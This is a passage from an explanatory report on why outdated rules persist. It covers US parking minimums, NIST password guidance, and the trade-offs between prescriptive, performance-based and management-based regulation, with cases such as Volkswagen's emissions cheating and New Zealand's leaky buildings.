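It is harder to show that repeal leads to more homes, because nobody can count the homes that builders would have put up under the old rules. Cities also tend to change several rules at once. Buffalo's repeal was part of the Green Code, which Streetsblog USA (2021) calls a sweeping zoning reform. From 2016, California made it much easier to build small second homes on existing lots, partly by limiting parking requirements, and yearly permits for them rose about 150-fold by 2022. Nobody can say how much of that rise was due to the parking changes.

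In 1999 Los Angeles made it easier to turn empty commercial buildings downtown into housing, and stopped requiring extra parking for the conversions. Developers created 6,500 homes there in less than ten years, more than in the previous thirty. Manville (2013) found that they provided about 1.2 spaces per rented apartment, which was more than the old code required, but that about half of these spaces were in other buildings. The old rule had mattered mainly because it restricted where the spaces could be. Other parts of the 1999 ordinance also helped, for example by sparing developers a lengthy application for each change of use, so the 6,500 homes can't all be credited to the parking change.

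In Champaign, density rose 79 per cent, from 95 apartments per acre to 170, but the average new apartment shrank from 2.6 bedrooms to 2.1. Bedrooms per acre therefore rose by about 45 per cent, from roughly 247 to 357. The university district's share of the region's new apartments rose from 43 to 67 per cent. Some of that growth may have come from builders who would otherwise have built elsewhere in the region, so the region may have gained fewer homes than the district did.

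California's Assembly Bill 2097 is a larger test. Since January 2023 it has barred cities from requiring parking within half a mile of a major transit stop, with some exceptions. Regardie (2024), in *Parking*, reported that high interest rates had slowed housing construction and that the first clear beneficiaries were restaurants and bars. Eddie Navarette, a consultant who helps their owners get permits, estimated that the law had cut the time for most of his projects by at least a third. His estimate covers only his own business, but it is plausible because a new restaurant in an old building no longer has to show that it has enough parking, so planners have less to check.

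The law's effect on housing also depends on how cities apply it. In UCLA Housing Voice's *Road Scholars on Parking Requirements with UC(LA)'s Amy Lee*, Lee describes interviews that she and two colleagues conducted with planners, developers and officials in six California cities. Cities disagreed about what counted as a major transit stop, partly because the definition depended on how often buses ran where two routes intersected. Some cities published generous maps, while others left developers to work out whether the law covered their land. One interviewee said the city would ignore the law until someone told it otherwise.

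Developers seldom fought back. Delay costs about $2,000 a day per $10 million of project cost, and a developer who sues a city will need permits from it again. Many also thought tenants would pay for parking, and did not want to cut it to zero. A developer with a legal right to build less parking can therefore still end up building what the city's planners prefer.

For Denver, the best-known figure comes from a model. Researchers at the University of Denver and Terner Labs, a housing non-profit, simulated the effect of repeal in *Examining Relationships between Eliminating Parking Minimums and New Housing Construction* (2025). For every lot in the city, the simulator finds the most profitable apartment building that the rules allow. It then estimates the probability that somebody will build it, based on how often Denver developers built on lots with similar financial prospects. The expected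 number of new homes is the sum over all lots:

$$\text{expected homes} = \sum_i n_i \, p_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of homes in the most profitable building on lot $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that somebody builds it. If that building would have 100 homes and a 10 per cent chance of being built, the lot counts as ten homes. Repeal can raise $n_i$ because homes can replace parking, and it can raise $p_i$ because the building costs less.

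The researchers ran 75 scenarios, combining five parking policies, five states of the economy and three assumptions about how much parking developers would provide voluntarily. In one scenario, the economy was somewhat weak and developers provided at least half a space per home near light rail and one space elsewhere. Repeal added about 460 homes a year to a baseline of 3,682, or 12.5 per cent. Across the five economies and the two realistic parking assumptions, repeal added an average of almost 450 homes a year, or nearly 8 per cent. Under the third assumption, that developers would build no parking unless the city required it, the largest gain was 1,785 homes.

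The simulation can hold everything else constant, unlike a real city, but it assumes how much parking developers would build voluntarily, so it cannot predict how they will respond. It also leaves out houses, condominiums and subsidised housing. Denver has since repealed its requirements and Dallas has cut many of its own, both in 2025. Large apartment blocks usually take about two years to build, so most of the buildings that could test the model are probably not finished.

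### Rents

The clearest evidence on rents comes from comparing homes with and without parking. In downtown Los Angeles, Manville found that apartments with parking included cost $283 a month more than similar apartments without it, in 2025 dollars. After the 1999 change, people without cars could save that difference by renting an apartment without a space. Their savings do not show that rents fell across the city.

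Repeal can lower rents in general only if it leads to more homes. Schwartz writes that builders largely pass the cost of parking on to tenants and buyers. In the Oakland study, however, land values fell by a third and developers' median profitability by a quarter after the requirement came in, so landowners and developers bore part of the cost. Repeal could reverse this, since a landowner whose lot can now hold more homes can ask a higher price for it. Tenants benefit only as the extra homes open and landlords compete to fill them. The UCLA Center for Parking Policy knew of no attempt to measure the effect of repeal on housing affordability across a whole city.

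Claims that repeal lowered rents are common. In *Wednesday’s Headlines Say*, Aued (2026) credits the end of parking requirements in Austin and Minneapolis with construction booms that brought rents down. But at about the same time, Minneapolis also began to allow three homes on lots previously reserved for one, and larger buildings along transit routes. The timing does not fit well in Austin, where rents were already falling when the council ended the requirements in November 2023, and most of the apartments that opened over the following year had received their permits under the old rules.

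## Why outdated rules stay in force

In May 2025 Dallas overhauled its parking code, the first major update since 1965 (Strong Towns, *What do these cities in Wisconsin and Texas have in common?*, 2025). By then planners had known for more than fifty years that cities copied their parking numbers from one another, and Shoup had published his criticism of the engineers' handbook 26 years earlier, so ignorance explains only part of the delay. Several other things can keep a rule in force after the reason for it has gone, and each leaves signs that people can look for in other kinds of rules.

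### What protects a bad number

People seldom object to a cost they never see. Michael Manville, the planning professor who studied the downtown conversions in Los Angeles, argues in The Atlantic's *How Parking Destroys Cities* that parking minimums take a cost that drivers should bear and hide it in the cost of buildings. The city's Walt Disney Concert Hall cost $274 million, including $100 million for its underground car park. Manville asks readers to imagine a mayor proposing a minimum number of fuel pumps on every plot. Most people would find this outrageous, although drivers need fuel as much as they need parking. People are probably also less likely to object to other rules that are expensive to comply with if the expense appears on no invoice and in no public budget.

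Often, too, nobody has the job of reviewing the rule. *Shifting Gears* (Gould 2022) reports that Columbus, Ohio, required 100 parking spaces for a block of 100 one-bedroom apartments in 1954 and 150 by 2022. In 2021 an assessment that the city had commissioned for a general rewrite of its zoning code found the parking requirements ineffective and often a poor match for demand. The city already had evidence of this, because builders asked for exemptions from the parking rules more often than from any others. But staff decide such requests one at a time and have no duty to look for patterns across them. A steady flow of exemptions from a rule with no scheduled review is a good sign of this problem.

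Officials also get more blame for removing a rule than for keeping it. Portland, Oregon, stopped requiring parking near public transport in 2002. About ten years later, during a severe housing shortage, developers were putting up 11 apartment buildings along 13 blocks of one street, seven of them without parking. The city surveyed 115 residents of new buildings and found that 72 per cent owned cars, and most of those owners parked on neighbourhood streets. The survey found plenty of free spaces nearby, but the neighbours did not believe it. Charlie Hales, who had championed the 2002 change as a councillor and was now mayor, suggested a moratorium on building. In 2013 the council again required parking, this time for apartment buildings with more than 30 homes.

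Tony Jordan, a local activist, told Gould that a builder who added a thirty-first apartment now also had to add six parking spaces. When builders stopped at 30, nobody protested, because nobody could know who would have rented the apartments they didn't build. A rule is likely to be protected in this way when officials agree that it is bad but want another city to act first.

Other rules can come to depend on an outdated requirement. When Portland began to require affordable homes in large buildings, it compensated builders by waiving their parking requirement. California lets developers who include subsidised homes provide less parking. A city that repeals its parking minimum can no longer offer this reward, so people who care only about housing may defend the parking rule. Some housing advocates in San Diego did so in 2019, when the city stopped requiring parking for homes near public transport.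 Siegman reports in *The Decline and Fall of Mandatory Parking Minimums* that Manville and colleagues later found the change had made fully affordable projects easier to finance, the opposite of what the advocates had feared. Anyone can check for such dependence by searching the rest of the law for provisions that cite the required number or offer relief from it.

Compliance also protects people from lawsuits. In Hollywood, the city let a developer build a 22-storey block of 300 apartments, taller than the standard zoning allowed and with less parking than it required, in return for certain conditions. A neighbourhood association sued, and in 2015 a judge voided the agreement. This left the finished building in breach of the zoning law, partly because it had too few parking spaces. A developer who had built every required space would have been safe on that point, whether or not anyone used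 them. Where this protection matters, people tend to justify compliance by citing a court, an insurer or an auditor, and say little about what the rule is for.

### Rules that cities keep in order to trade them away

A Hollywood developer won the right to build fewer parking spaces by promising to preserve the front of a Spaghetti Factory restaurant on the site. The restaurant turned out to be too dilapidated to save, so the developer demolished it and rebuilt the façade, which led to a lawsuit. A façade does not change how many people drive to a building, but as Manville (2021) points out in *The Pretext Problem*, the same tower on the same site needed 300 parking spaces without the old façade and fewer with it.

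Manville calls such a rule pretextual because the city values it for what developers will do to escape it. He traces the practice to the 1980s, when limits on property taxes left US cities short of money while new environmental and preservation laws gave them more power over building. Cities began to pay for parks and affordable homes by negotiating with developers. Manville and Osman (2017), in *Motivations for Growth Revolts*, argue that this gives cities a reason to regulate more heavily than they otherwise would and to write rules mainly for bargaining. The best rule for bargaining is onerous and unnecessary, so that developers will pay to avoid it and the city loses little by waiving it.

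A parking minimum that a city keeps as leverage to obtain affordable housing is a repurposed rule, and evidence about parking will not persuade its defenders. In 2021 the California branch of the American Planning Association declined to support AB 1401, a bill that would have banned parking requirements near public transport. According to Manville, the association argued that the requirements gave cities this leverage, not that the parking was needed.

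This can reasonably be defended, because planners need some discretion to handle oddly shaped plots they cannot foresee, and a city that cannot raise taxes may have no other way to pay for a park. Manville objects that residents can no longer tell from the zoning code what their city wants. A height limit may mean that the city wants low buildings, or that it wants money for letting developers build higher. Discretion also invites corruption. In Los Angeles, where builders need special approval for almost everything, some developers bribed at least one council member. Strong Towns' *Pretextual Planning is Absolutely Everywhere* adds that only large developers can afford long negotiations, so small ones drop out.

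The bargaining may not work well. Schieferdecker, in a 2021 blog post about Minneapolis, compares it to taking a hostage, which succeeds only if the hostage matters more to the other side than to the hostage-taker. If the developer refuses to bargain and builds the parking, the city gets a worse building. Many developers want the parking anyway and would pay little to avoid it. A trade can still benefit both sides, contrary to Schieferdecker's claim that a city can never gain more than it gives. If waiving ten spaces saves a developer $400,000 and the city has no use for the spaces, both gain from a $300,000 contribution to a park. But the city can make such trades only where the rule requires more parking than the developer wants, and the rule still applies to every builder who does not negotiate. Neighbouring St. Paul, which was then choosing between abolishing its minimums and lowering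 them while keeping them as leverage, abolished them later that year.

### Password rules as a second case

Parking rules could be unusual because they involve land, neighbours and local elections. Password rules involve none of these, and the body that gave the old advice has publicly withdrawn it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, issued its advice in 2004. An appendix to NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* measures the strength of a password in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses that an attacker needs. For a random password of $l$ characters from an alphabet of $b$ symbols, the strength is:

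$$H = l \log_2 b$$

An eight-character password chosen at random from the 94 characters on a keyboard has about 52.4 bits of entropy. People do not choose at random, so NIST estimated 18 bits for a user-chosen password of that length. It based the estimate on older experiments on how well people can guess the next letter of an English text. It added 6 bits if the system rejected common words and another 6 if it required capitals and non-letters, for a total of 30.

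NIST guessed at the bonus for capitals and symbols in passwords. It wrote that it had little data on what people choose under such rules, and told readers to treat its estimates as "a very rough rule of thumb". It also predicted that users would put the capital at the start and the symbol at the end.

That appendix mentions regular password changes only in worked examples, at intervals of two and ten years, and the arithmetic does not support shorter ones. NIST wanted an attacker to have at most a 1 in 16,384 ($2^{14}$) chance of guessing a password during its lifetime, so it could allow $2^{30}/2^{14} = 65{,}536$ wrong guesses at a 30-bit password. If the system locks the account for a day after six wrong guesses, an attacker gets 4,380 attempts in two years and would need about 30 years to reach that limit.

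This calculation covers only guessing at the login page. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) describes a different rationale for the common 90-day limit. Security staff hoped that users would change their passwords before an attacker could try all the possibilities, and that any leaked password list would soon be out of date.

In 2017 NIST reversed its advice, saying that organisations should not require mixtures of characters and should not force password changes without evidence that the account had been compromised. Researchers had found that people who must change a password usually alter the old one slightly. In a 2010 study, software that applied common alterations worked out 41 per cent of new passwords from the old ones, given unlimited offline guesses. Leaked password databases had also supplied the data that NIST lacked in 2004. NIST's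 *Strength of Passwords* explains that a user who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" if required to include a capital, a number and a symbol.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed "should not" to "shall not" for both practices and set a 15-character minimum for passwords that protect an account by themselves. The revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments.

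Many organisations still follow the old advice. Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, checked the published policies of 135 US and Canadian universities and colleges, with data updated to May 2025:

| Policy | Required for everyone | Required for some | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular password changes | 27% | 10% | 13% |
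| Set mixtures of characters | 46% | 10% | 13% |

These are published policies, which IT staff may not always enforce. But the sample consisted of highly ranked institutions, so Apthorpe and colleagues expect the rest of the sector to do worse.

By contrast, many public websites seem never to have adopted the complexity rules, so the old advice does not survive everywhere. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) covered 20,119 sites in December 2021. More than 80 per cent did not require capitals, and about 12 per cent accepted a one-character password.

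The best evidence on why organisations keep the old rules comes from Germany, where the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) stopped recommending regular password changes in 2020. Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed companies through the BSI's newsletter. The share that required a change every 90 days fell from 33 per cent in 2019 to 6 per cent in 2023, but 45 per cent of the 80 companies in the 2023 survey still made passwords expire after some period. The share of all German companies with expiry rules may well be higher, since newsletter readers are more likely than others to know the current advice.

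Of the 36 people who gave a reason in 2023, 17 said that regular changes improved security. Five cited official requirements, four cited their chief executive or internal policy, and three cited customers. One company was dropping the rule but still had to convince its auditor. These answers fit the mechanisms of dependence and legal protection, but the most common reason was that people still thought the rule worked. The media may encourage this belief. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated from a Research Perspective* notes that many outlets still urge people to change their passwords every 1 February.

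Reviewing the original rule is not enough when other institutions have copied it. NIST revised its guideline in 2011, 2013, 2017 and 2025, but each university and company had made its own copy of the advice, and the revisions did not change those copies. Parking codes had also copied the engineers' handbook, so better editions of the handbook did not update them.

There is less evidence that fear of blame keeps outdated rules in force. One university introduced regular password changes while telling users that experts no longer recommended them, and chose an interval between 90 days and never. This looks like an attempt to avoid criticism from both sides, although the university said it wanted to limit the use of stolen accounts.

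### How parking minimums finally fell

Parking reformers succeeded when they found ways around these obstacles. The first was to make the hidden cost visible by including parking in a wider housing reform. Michael Andersen of the Sightline Institute, whom Siegman quotes, argues that this shifts attention from the parking residents may lose to the cheaper homes they could gain. Oregon did this in a 2019 law that allowed duplexes and townhouses across the state.

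Dallas made the same argument. The city adds more than 170,000 people every ten years, and housing construction had not kept up. The council voted 14–1 to end parking requirements downtown, near stations, and for historic buildings, small restaurants and shops, and most new homes. Dallas kept some requirements, whereas Austin had abolished nearly all of its in 2023 by a vote of 8–2.

State governments have also removed parking rules by overriding cities. Siegman, a transport planner who has worked on parking since 1992, told Gould that almost all productive reform would come from above the city level, because people see the benefits of parking rules as almost entirely local. State legislators do not have to face the residents of one street, and a council that dislikes the rule can let the state take the blame. In 2022 an Oregon state commission ended parking requirements near public transport,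 and for affordable housing and small homes, in the state's eight largest metropolitan regions. Nearly 50 cities then had to choose between abolishing their remaining requirements and adopting other ways to manage parking. California passed AB 2097, a law with similar aims, the same year, on its third attempt.

Repeal of parking minimums spread partly by imitation, as the minimums themselves had. Fayetteville, Arkansas, dropped its parking requirements for commercial buildings in 2015. Quin Thompson, a planner there, had kept a mental list of properties that seemed permanently unusable because they had no room for parking, and he says buyers quickly redeveloped all of them. Hartford, Connecticut, repealed its requirements downtown in 2016 and citywide in 2017. Gould writes that the growing number of such cities gives political cover to officials who do not want to go first. The copying was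 slow, and in March 2026 *Parking Standards Revisions* (Dansie, 2026) was still explaining the problems with minimums to the planning commission of Springdale, Utah, and describing research on them that went back to the early 2000s.

Some cities dealt directly with the fear of crowded streets. In the West End of Vancouver, Canada, more than 6,000 drivers held $6-a-month permits for 2,747 kerb spaces, although 94 per cent of residents had access to a space off the street. In 2017 the city raised the price to $30 and installed more meters. Before the change, one block in five met the city's target of being less than 85 per cent full at the busiest time, and within two years every block did. Portland took a similar course in 2016. Residents of its Northwest neighbourhood asked the council to extend the parking requirements there, but a study found that these would have made 23 per cent of the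 neighbourhood's newly built homes illegal, and the council improved the street-permit scheme instead.

Nobody has measured how much each of these approaches contributed, and many places combined them. Repeal is also not always permanent. Albemarle, North Carolina, dropped nearly all its requirements about twenty years before its planning director arrived, and he worries that they will return now that the town is growing.

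### The case for caution

In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton made the classic argument for leaving old rules alone. People can forget the reason for a rule while they still need the rule, so a reformer who finds a fence across a road and sees no use for it should not remove it until he knows why somebody put it there.

When the German office dropped its advice to change passwords regularly, it told companies to detect compromised passwords in other ways, for instance by watching for logins from two places at once. It still allows companies that cannot do this to require regular changes. Of the 66 people who told Gerlitz and colleagues about such checks, 25 said their companies had none. In those companies, an expiry date may be the only thing that eventually locks out a thief, so some of the 45 per cent may be following current advice. However, only four of the 36 people who explained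 their rule gave this reason.

A rule's forgotten purpose may also have been a bad one. According to Strong Towns, the developer who pushed for America's first zone reserved for single-family houses, in Berkeley, California, in 1916, openly wanted to keep Black residents out. The code did not mention race. Finding out why a rule exists can therefore strengthen the case for repealing it.

Another reason for caution is that people study parking minimums, sealed-beam headlamps and password rules because these rules failed, while hardly anyone writes about an old standard for staircase width that still works well. Cases of failure can show how a bad rule survives, but not what share of old rules are bad. Strong Towns guesses that about 90 per cent of a typical local code has no good direct justification, but a reliable figure would require checking a random sample of old rules.

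A rule's age is weak evidence for or against its usefulness. Some people argue that a rule must be useful if it has lasted for decades, but this would follow only if people reliably got rid of harmful rules, and the history of parking rules shows that they don't.

A city unsure whether it still needs a rule can first suspend it in one district, as Hartford did. If the rule had a forgotten use, the problem will appear there, and the city can restore the rule, as Portland did. This works for parking because complaints about full streets arrive within a few years. It works much less well for rules that guard against rare disasters, since a district could go twenty years without a fire-safety rule and have no serious fire.

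## Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules compared

Reformers' standard remedy for outdated design rules has long been to set a goal and let firms choose how to meet it. In 1993 President Clinton ordered US agencies to write performance objectives where they could, and every later administration up to 2019 kept the order in force, according to Montgomery and colleagues. The remedy works less well than its supporters expect, because performance-based rules also contain fixed numbers and regulators often cannot tell whether a firm has met the goal.

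### Who does the work under each type

The three types of rule divide work differently between the regulator and the firm, especially the work of finding a solution and proving that it is good enough.

| | Prescriptive | Performance-based | Management-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator writes | The equipment, quantity or procedure | A result, a pass mark and a test | The steps of planning and the topics a plan must cover |
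| What the firm must show | That it has the equipment or followed the procedure | That it passes the test | A plan and records, and usually that it follows the plan |
| What the inspector checks | Whether the equipment is there | A measurement, or a model's prediction | The plan and the records, sometimes with samples |
| Who pays to find a solution | The regulator, once for everyone | Each firm | Each firm, which also pays to document it |
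| How the rule ages | Quickly, if better methods appear | More slowly, until the pass mark or test stops matching the goal | Slowly, if firms keep their plans up to date |

Having firms rather than the regulator find a solution saves money if they can use what they know about their own plants, but wastes it if a thousand small firms each pay a consultant to find the same answer.

Inspectors' work changes most under management-based rules. US meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method called "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting bacteria. Under the 1996 rules, a plant does not need approval for its safety plan, but inspectors can read the plan and all its records and take their own samples. The plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated meat.

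Some management-based rules also require firms to keep their plans current. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, adopted such a rule for hazardous chemicals in 1992, after an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had killed more than 2,000 people. Firms must revise their procedures when their processes, technology or knowledge change, certify the procedures every year, and audit compliance every three years. This makes the people who are likely to learn of a change first responsible for updating the procedures.

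Other management-based rules are much weaker. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and to have a state-authorised planner certify it. But they do not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it.

Performance-based rules also vary in how specific they are. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports on a workshop that brought together researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies. One of its examples is a rule about plants beside railway tracks. A loose version requires that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, which leaves the railway and the inspector to use their judgement. A tight version requires the plants to stay at least three feet from the track. Anyone with a tape measure can check the tight version, but it is close to a prescriptive rule, and three feet may be too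 little on a bend.

### Which type fits which problem

Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can usually work out how to reduce a harm more cheaply than the government can, but has little reason to spend money on it or to share what it knows. They argue that the best type of rule depends on how costly it is for the government to measure the outcome and how alike the regulated firms are. Firms count as alike only if they work in similar ways now and their technology is stable over time.

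| | Outcome cheap to measure | Outcome costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms alike, technology stable | Prescriptive or performance-based | Prescriptive |
| Firms differ, or technology changes | Performance-based | Management-based |

If the government can measure the outcome cheaply, it can write a performance-based rule that sets a target and lets firms meet it in different ways. If the firms are alike, it can find one good method and write a prescriptive rule that requires all of them to use it. If neither is true, only the firms know enough about their own operations, so the government writes a management-based rule that requires them to plan, and it checks how well they plan.

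Performance-based rules work well for factory chimney emissions. Factories differ a great deal, but a monitor in the chimney can measure emissions continuously. Meat plants also differ, but inspectors cannot see bacteria, so food safety is harder to regulate this way. Chemical accidents are rare, so a plant that has gone twenty years without one may be safe or just lucky. US regulators use management-based rules for both food safety and chemical accidents.

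When the government wrote the sealed-beam headlamp rule, the framework would have supported a prescriptive rule, because all cars used much the same lamps and it was hard to measure how far a given lamp prevented crashes. Once car makers had developed other kinds of lamp, the technology was no longer stable and the rule no longer fitted. Under the framework, firms' requests for permission to do things differently are therefore an early sign that a prescriptive rule is becoming outdated.

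Parking minimums were never a good fit, because restaurants and apartment blocks differ too much for one ratio to suit them all. A city can easily measure how full its street parking is, as Vancouver did block by block. But the count does not show which buildings the drivers were visiting, so the city could not easily hold each builder to a result. It can still use the count to set prices for its own permits and meters.

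The conditions Coglianese and Lazer describe are necessary but not sufficient, so a rule of the right type can still fail. Management-based rules work only if the regulator can make firms plan seriously and then follow their plans. US meat inspection shows how difficult this is. A ground-beef plant owned by ConAgra had repeated problems from January 2001, but federal inspectors took no action. In summer 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat that officials had linked to an outbreak of *E. coli*. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, adds that many inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to judge the plants' plans.

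The meat rules also have a performance-based part, in which government laboratories test samples for *Salmonella* against an enforceable limit. When May wrote, the department lacked the data to justify such a limit for *E. coli*. Inspectors checked that plants ran *E. coli* tests but could not take enforcement action based on the results.

### The case for performance-based rules, and the evidence

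Under a performance-based rule, a firm with a new technology does not have to wait for an amendment the way makers of adaptive headlamps did for almost nine years. The agency has to act only when the goal, the pass mark or the test needs to change. Firms also have a reason to look for cheaper methods, since they keep the savings.

Writing a performance-based rule also makes the regulator state what it wants. Several people at the 2002 workshop described prescriptive rules as a fig leaf, because the level of safety they produce may be unknown. A city that wrote a performance-based rule instead of a parking minimum would have had to decide how full its streets could be, which most codes never specified.

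These arguments are plausible, but few people have tested them. Several workshop participants thought performance-based rules were better in the vast majority of cases, but the group generally agreed that there were hardly any studies to support this. Fifteen years later, Coglianese's *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) found that little had changed and called the reasons for supporting such rules "largely theoretical and conjectural".

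*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese's summary of his review in The Regulatory Review, describes four problems with performance-based rules. One is that they do not end conflict. For example, environmental groups and businesses have both often sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its emissions limits.

Another problem, which he calls tunnel vision, arises when a regulator measures one goal and firms sacrifice others to meet it. US regulators required medicine bottles to pass a test of whether children could open them. Adults also found the bottles hard to open, and many left them uncapped, which made it easier for children to poison themselves. Similarly, the original air bag test used a dummy the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed air bags to inflate with enough force to protect someone that size. Some of these killed children and smaller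 adults in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators later rewrote both tests.

The remaining two problems are fraud and what Coglianese calls "teaching to the test", in which a firm meets the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Both have occurred with diesel engines.

### Diesel engines that behaved differently in the laboratory

US law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a gas that helps to form harmful ozone, a diesel car may emit. The maker chooses how to meet the limit and shows in a laboratory test that the car complies. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the test, meet the limit while connected to the laboratory's monitors, and then switch to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy. They emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The deception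 lasted nearly seven years and came to light because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes a very similar earlier case, in which EPA sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines in 1998. The test for these engines averaged emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines met the limit on this test, but after some time on the open road, their computers changed the fuel mix to improve performance. The trucks released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The makers denied that their software was an illegal "defeat device" and settled for $83 million.

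The truck case also shows how a test can become outdated. *New tech, old regs*, an article in the trade magazine FleetOwner that is sympathetic to the makers, explains that EPA's test imitated stop-and-go driving. At the end of the 1980s the agency announced limits so strict that makers had to invent technology to meet them, and they responded with electronic engine controls. With older mechanical controls, an engine that ran cleanly in the test would probably have run fairly cleanly elsewhere, because its maker had few ways to make it behave differently. With electronic controls, a clean test result was no longer a reliable sign of how the engine ran elsewhere, but EPA kept using the test to certify engines.

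EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) then required truck engine makers to measure emissions with portable equipment on vehicles in use, starting with the 2007 model year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* also lets the agency test heavy engines under normal driving conditions, not only in the set test. But the 2005 programme covered only heavy-duty vehicles, and Volkswagen began cheating with passenger cars a few years later.

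A prescriptive rule would not necessarily have stopped Volkswagen. If the law had required a particular device for cleaning the exhaust, the company could have programmed the car to turn it off outside the laboratory. Firms also exploit detailed rules. Decker cites studies that blame the collapse of the US companies Enron and WorldCom partly on accountants who followed detailed accounting rules to the letter while defeating their purpose. Still, performance-based rules make cheating harder to notice, because an inspector who finds an unfamiliar design has no reason to suspect it.

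### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code, which came into force in January 1993. The government wanted more innovation and lower costs. A builder could follow an "acceptable solution" published by a new Building Industry Authority, or propose an "alternative solution" and support it with tests, expert advice or comparison with approved documents. The act also let private certifiers compete with local councils, which had to accept their certificates. It did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction.

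From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand's cities. They had no eaves, and often no gap behind their smooth outer walls for water to drain. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its storms drove rain into cracks in these walls. The trapped water rotted the timber frames, which were often untreated from 1995 on. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that about 42,000 homes had leaks (range 22,000 to 89,000) and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices.

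Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) write in *Weathertight buildings* that many people see this disaster as a "canonical example" of how not to implement performance-based rules. May compares New Zealand with Vancouver and parts of the United States, where codes were more prescriptive but similar walls also leaked. Vancouver banned the walls until Canada updated its code, and US authorities revised their model code. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but that somebody would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

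The problem lasted so long because of how New Zealand checked building work. According to the official reviews that May summarises, the code contained little detail about keeping out moisture, many private certifiers were poorly trained, and neither they nor the councils could judge unfamiliar wall systems. Developers could choose where to build and who would certify the work, so certifiers and councils that wanted business had a reason to be lenient. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also points to weak feedback, since each local authority enforced the code separately, much as Columbus handled parking exemptions one at a time.

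The repair bill is also a poor measure of the reform's cost. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, points out that building prices roughly doubled between 1991 and 2008, so the NZ$11.3 billion bill is about NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices. Some leaks would have happened without the reform, and the bill leaves out the benefits of cheaper building methods. Layton thinks the reform may have produced a net gain, though he does not claim to have shown this.

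The costs also fell on people who had not chosen the designs. Many builders had gone out of business by the time owners sued. New Zealand law lets an owner recover the whole loss from any party at fault, so councils often had to pay other parties' shares. Under a later scheme, the government and participating councils each offered to pay a quarter of the approved repair costs. A performance-based rule makes the firm responsible for its choice of method, but this has little effect if the firm no longer exists when the method fails.

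New Zealand's official inquiries endorsed the performance-based approach. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the regime that replaced the 1991 one in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative. Councils now needed accreditation to approve buildings. Private certifiers could also apply, but none had accreditation when Layton wrote.

### How a performance-based rule expires

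Montgomery and colleagues divide a performance standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. For adaptive headlamps, the requirement is that the beam must not dazzle other drivers, the criterion is the maximum light allowed at each distance, and the test is a set procedure for measuring it. The requirement may stay sensible for a long time, but the criterion and the test depend on facts and technology, so they can become outdated, just as the numbers in a prescriptive rule can.

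OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air are an example of an outdated criterion. The agency adopted them in 1971 under a power that let it skip public hearings and comments. Over the next 18 years it issued only 24 rules for individual substances, and in 1989 it tried to revise the limits for 428 substances at once. A federal appeals court found that the evidence did not support the new limits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), and most of the old ones stayed in force. The trade magazine ISHN reported in *OSHA* (2015) that 95 per cent of the limits had not changed since 1971 and that the head of the agency called them "dangerously out of date". Employers can choose any method to meet the limits, but that does not help workers if the limits are too high.

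Fuel economy rules have an old test. Under the U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy*, EPA must measure passenger cars by the procedures it used for the 1975 model year, or by ones that give comparable results. These combine a simulated city drive, weighted at 55 per cent, with a highway drive weighted at 45 per cent. The formula, where $F$ is miles per gallon, is:

$$F_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.55}{F_{\text{city}}} + \dfrac{0.45}{F_{\text{highway}}}}$$

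A car that gets 30 miles per gallon in the city and 45 on the highway has a combined figure of 35.3. If the city and highway weights were swapped, the same car would get 36.7. The weights, and the speeds and stops in each simulated drive, are based on assumptions about how Americans drive.

Keeping an old test has the advantage that EPA cannot freely change it to make a fuel economy standard stricter or looser while the published number stays the same. But a fixed test misses anything that engineers did not measure in 1975. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient Safe Vehicles Rule III* (2025) proposes standards for model years up to 2031 that still rest on these two drives, and sets them without adjusting for air conditioning or for technologies that save fuel mainly outside the test. NHTSA can change the standards by regulation, but only Congress can allow a test that gives substantially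 different results.

How a regulator sets a performance limit also affects how the limit becomes outdated. Coglianese and colleagues distinguish limits based on an acceptable level of risk from limits based on what known technology can achieve. A risk-based limit becomes outdated when scientists learn more about the harm. A technology-based limit can become outdated as soon as engineers improve the technology, because firms could then do better but the rule would not require it.

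### Goals with an optional prescriptive route

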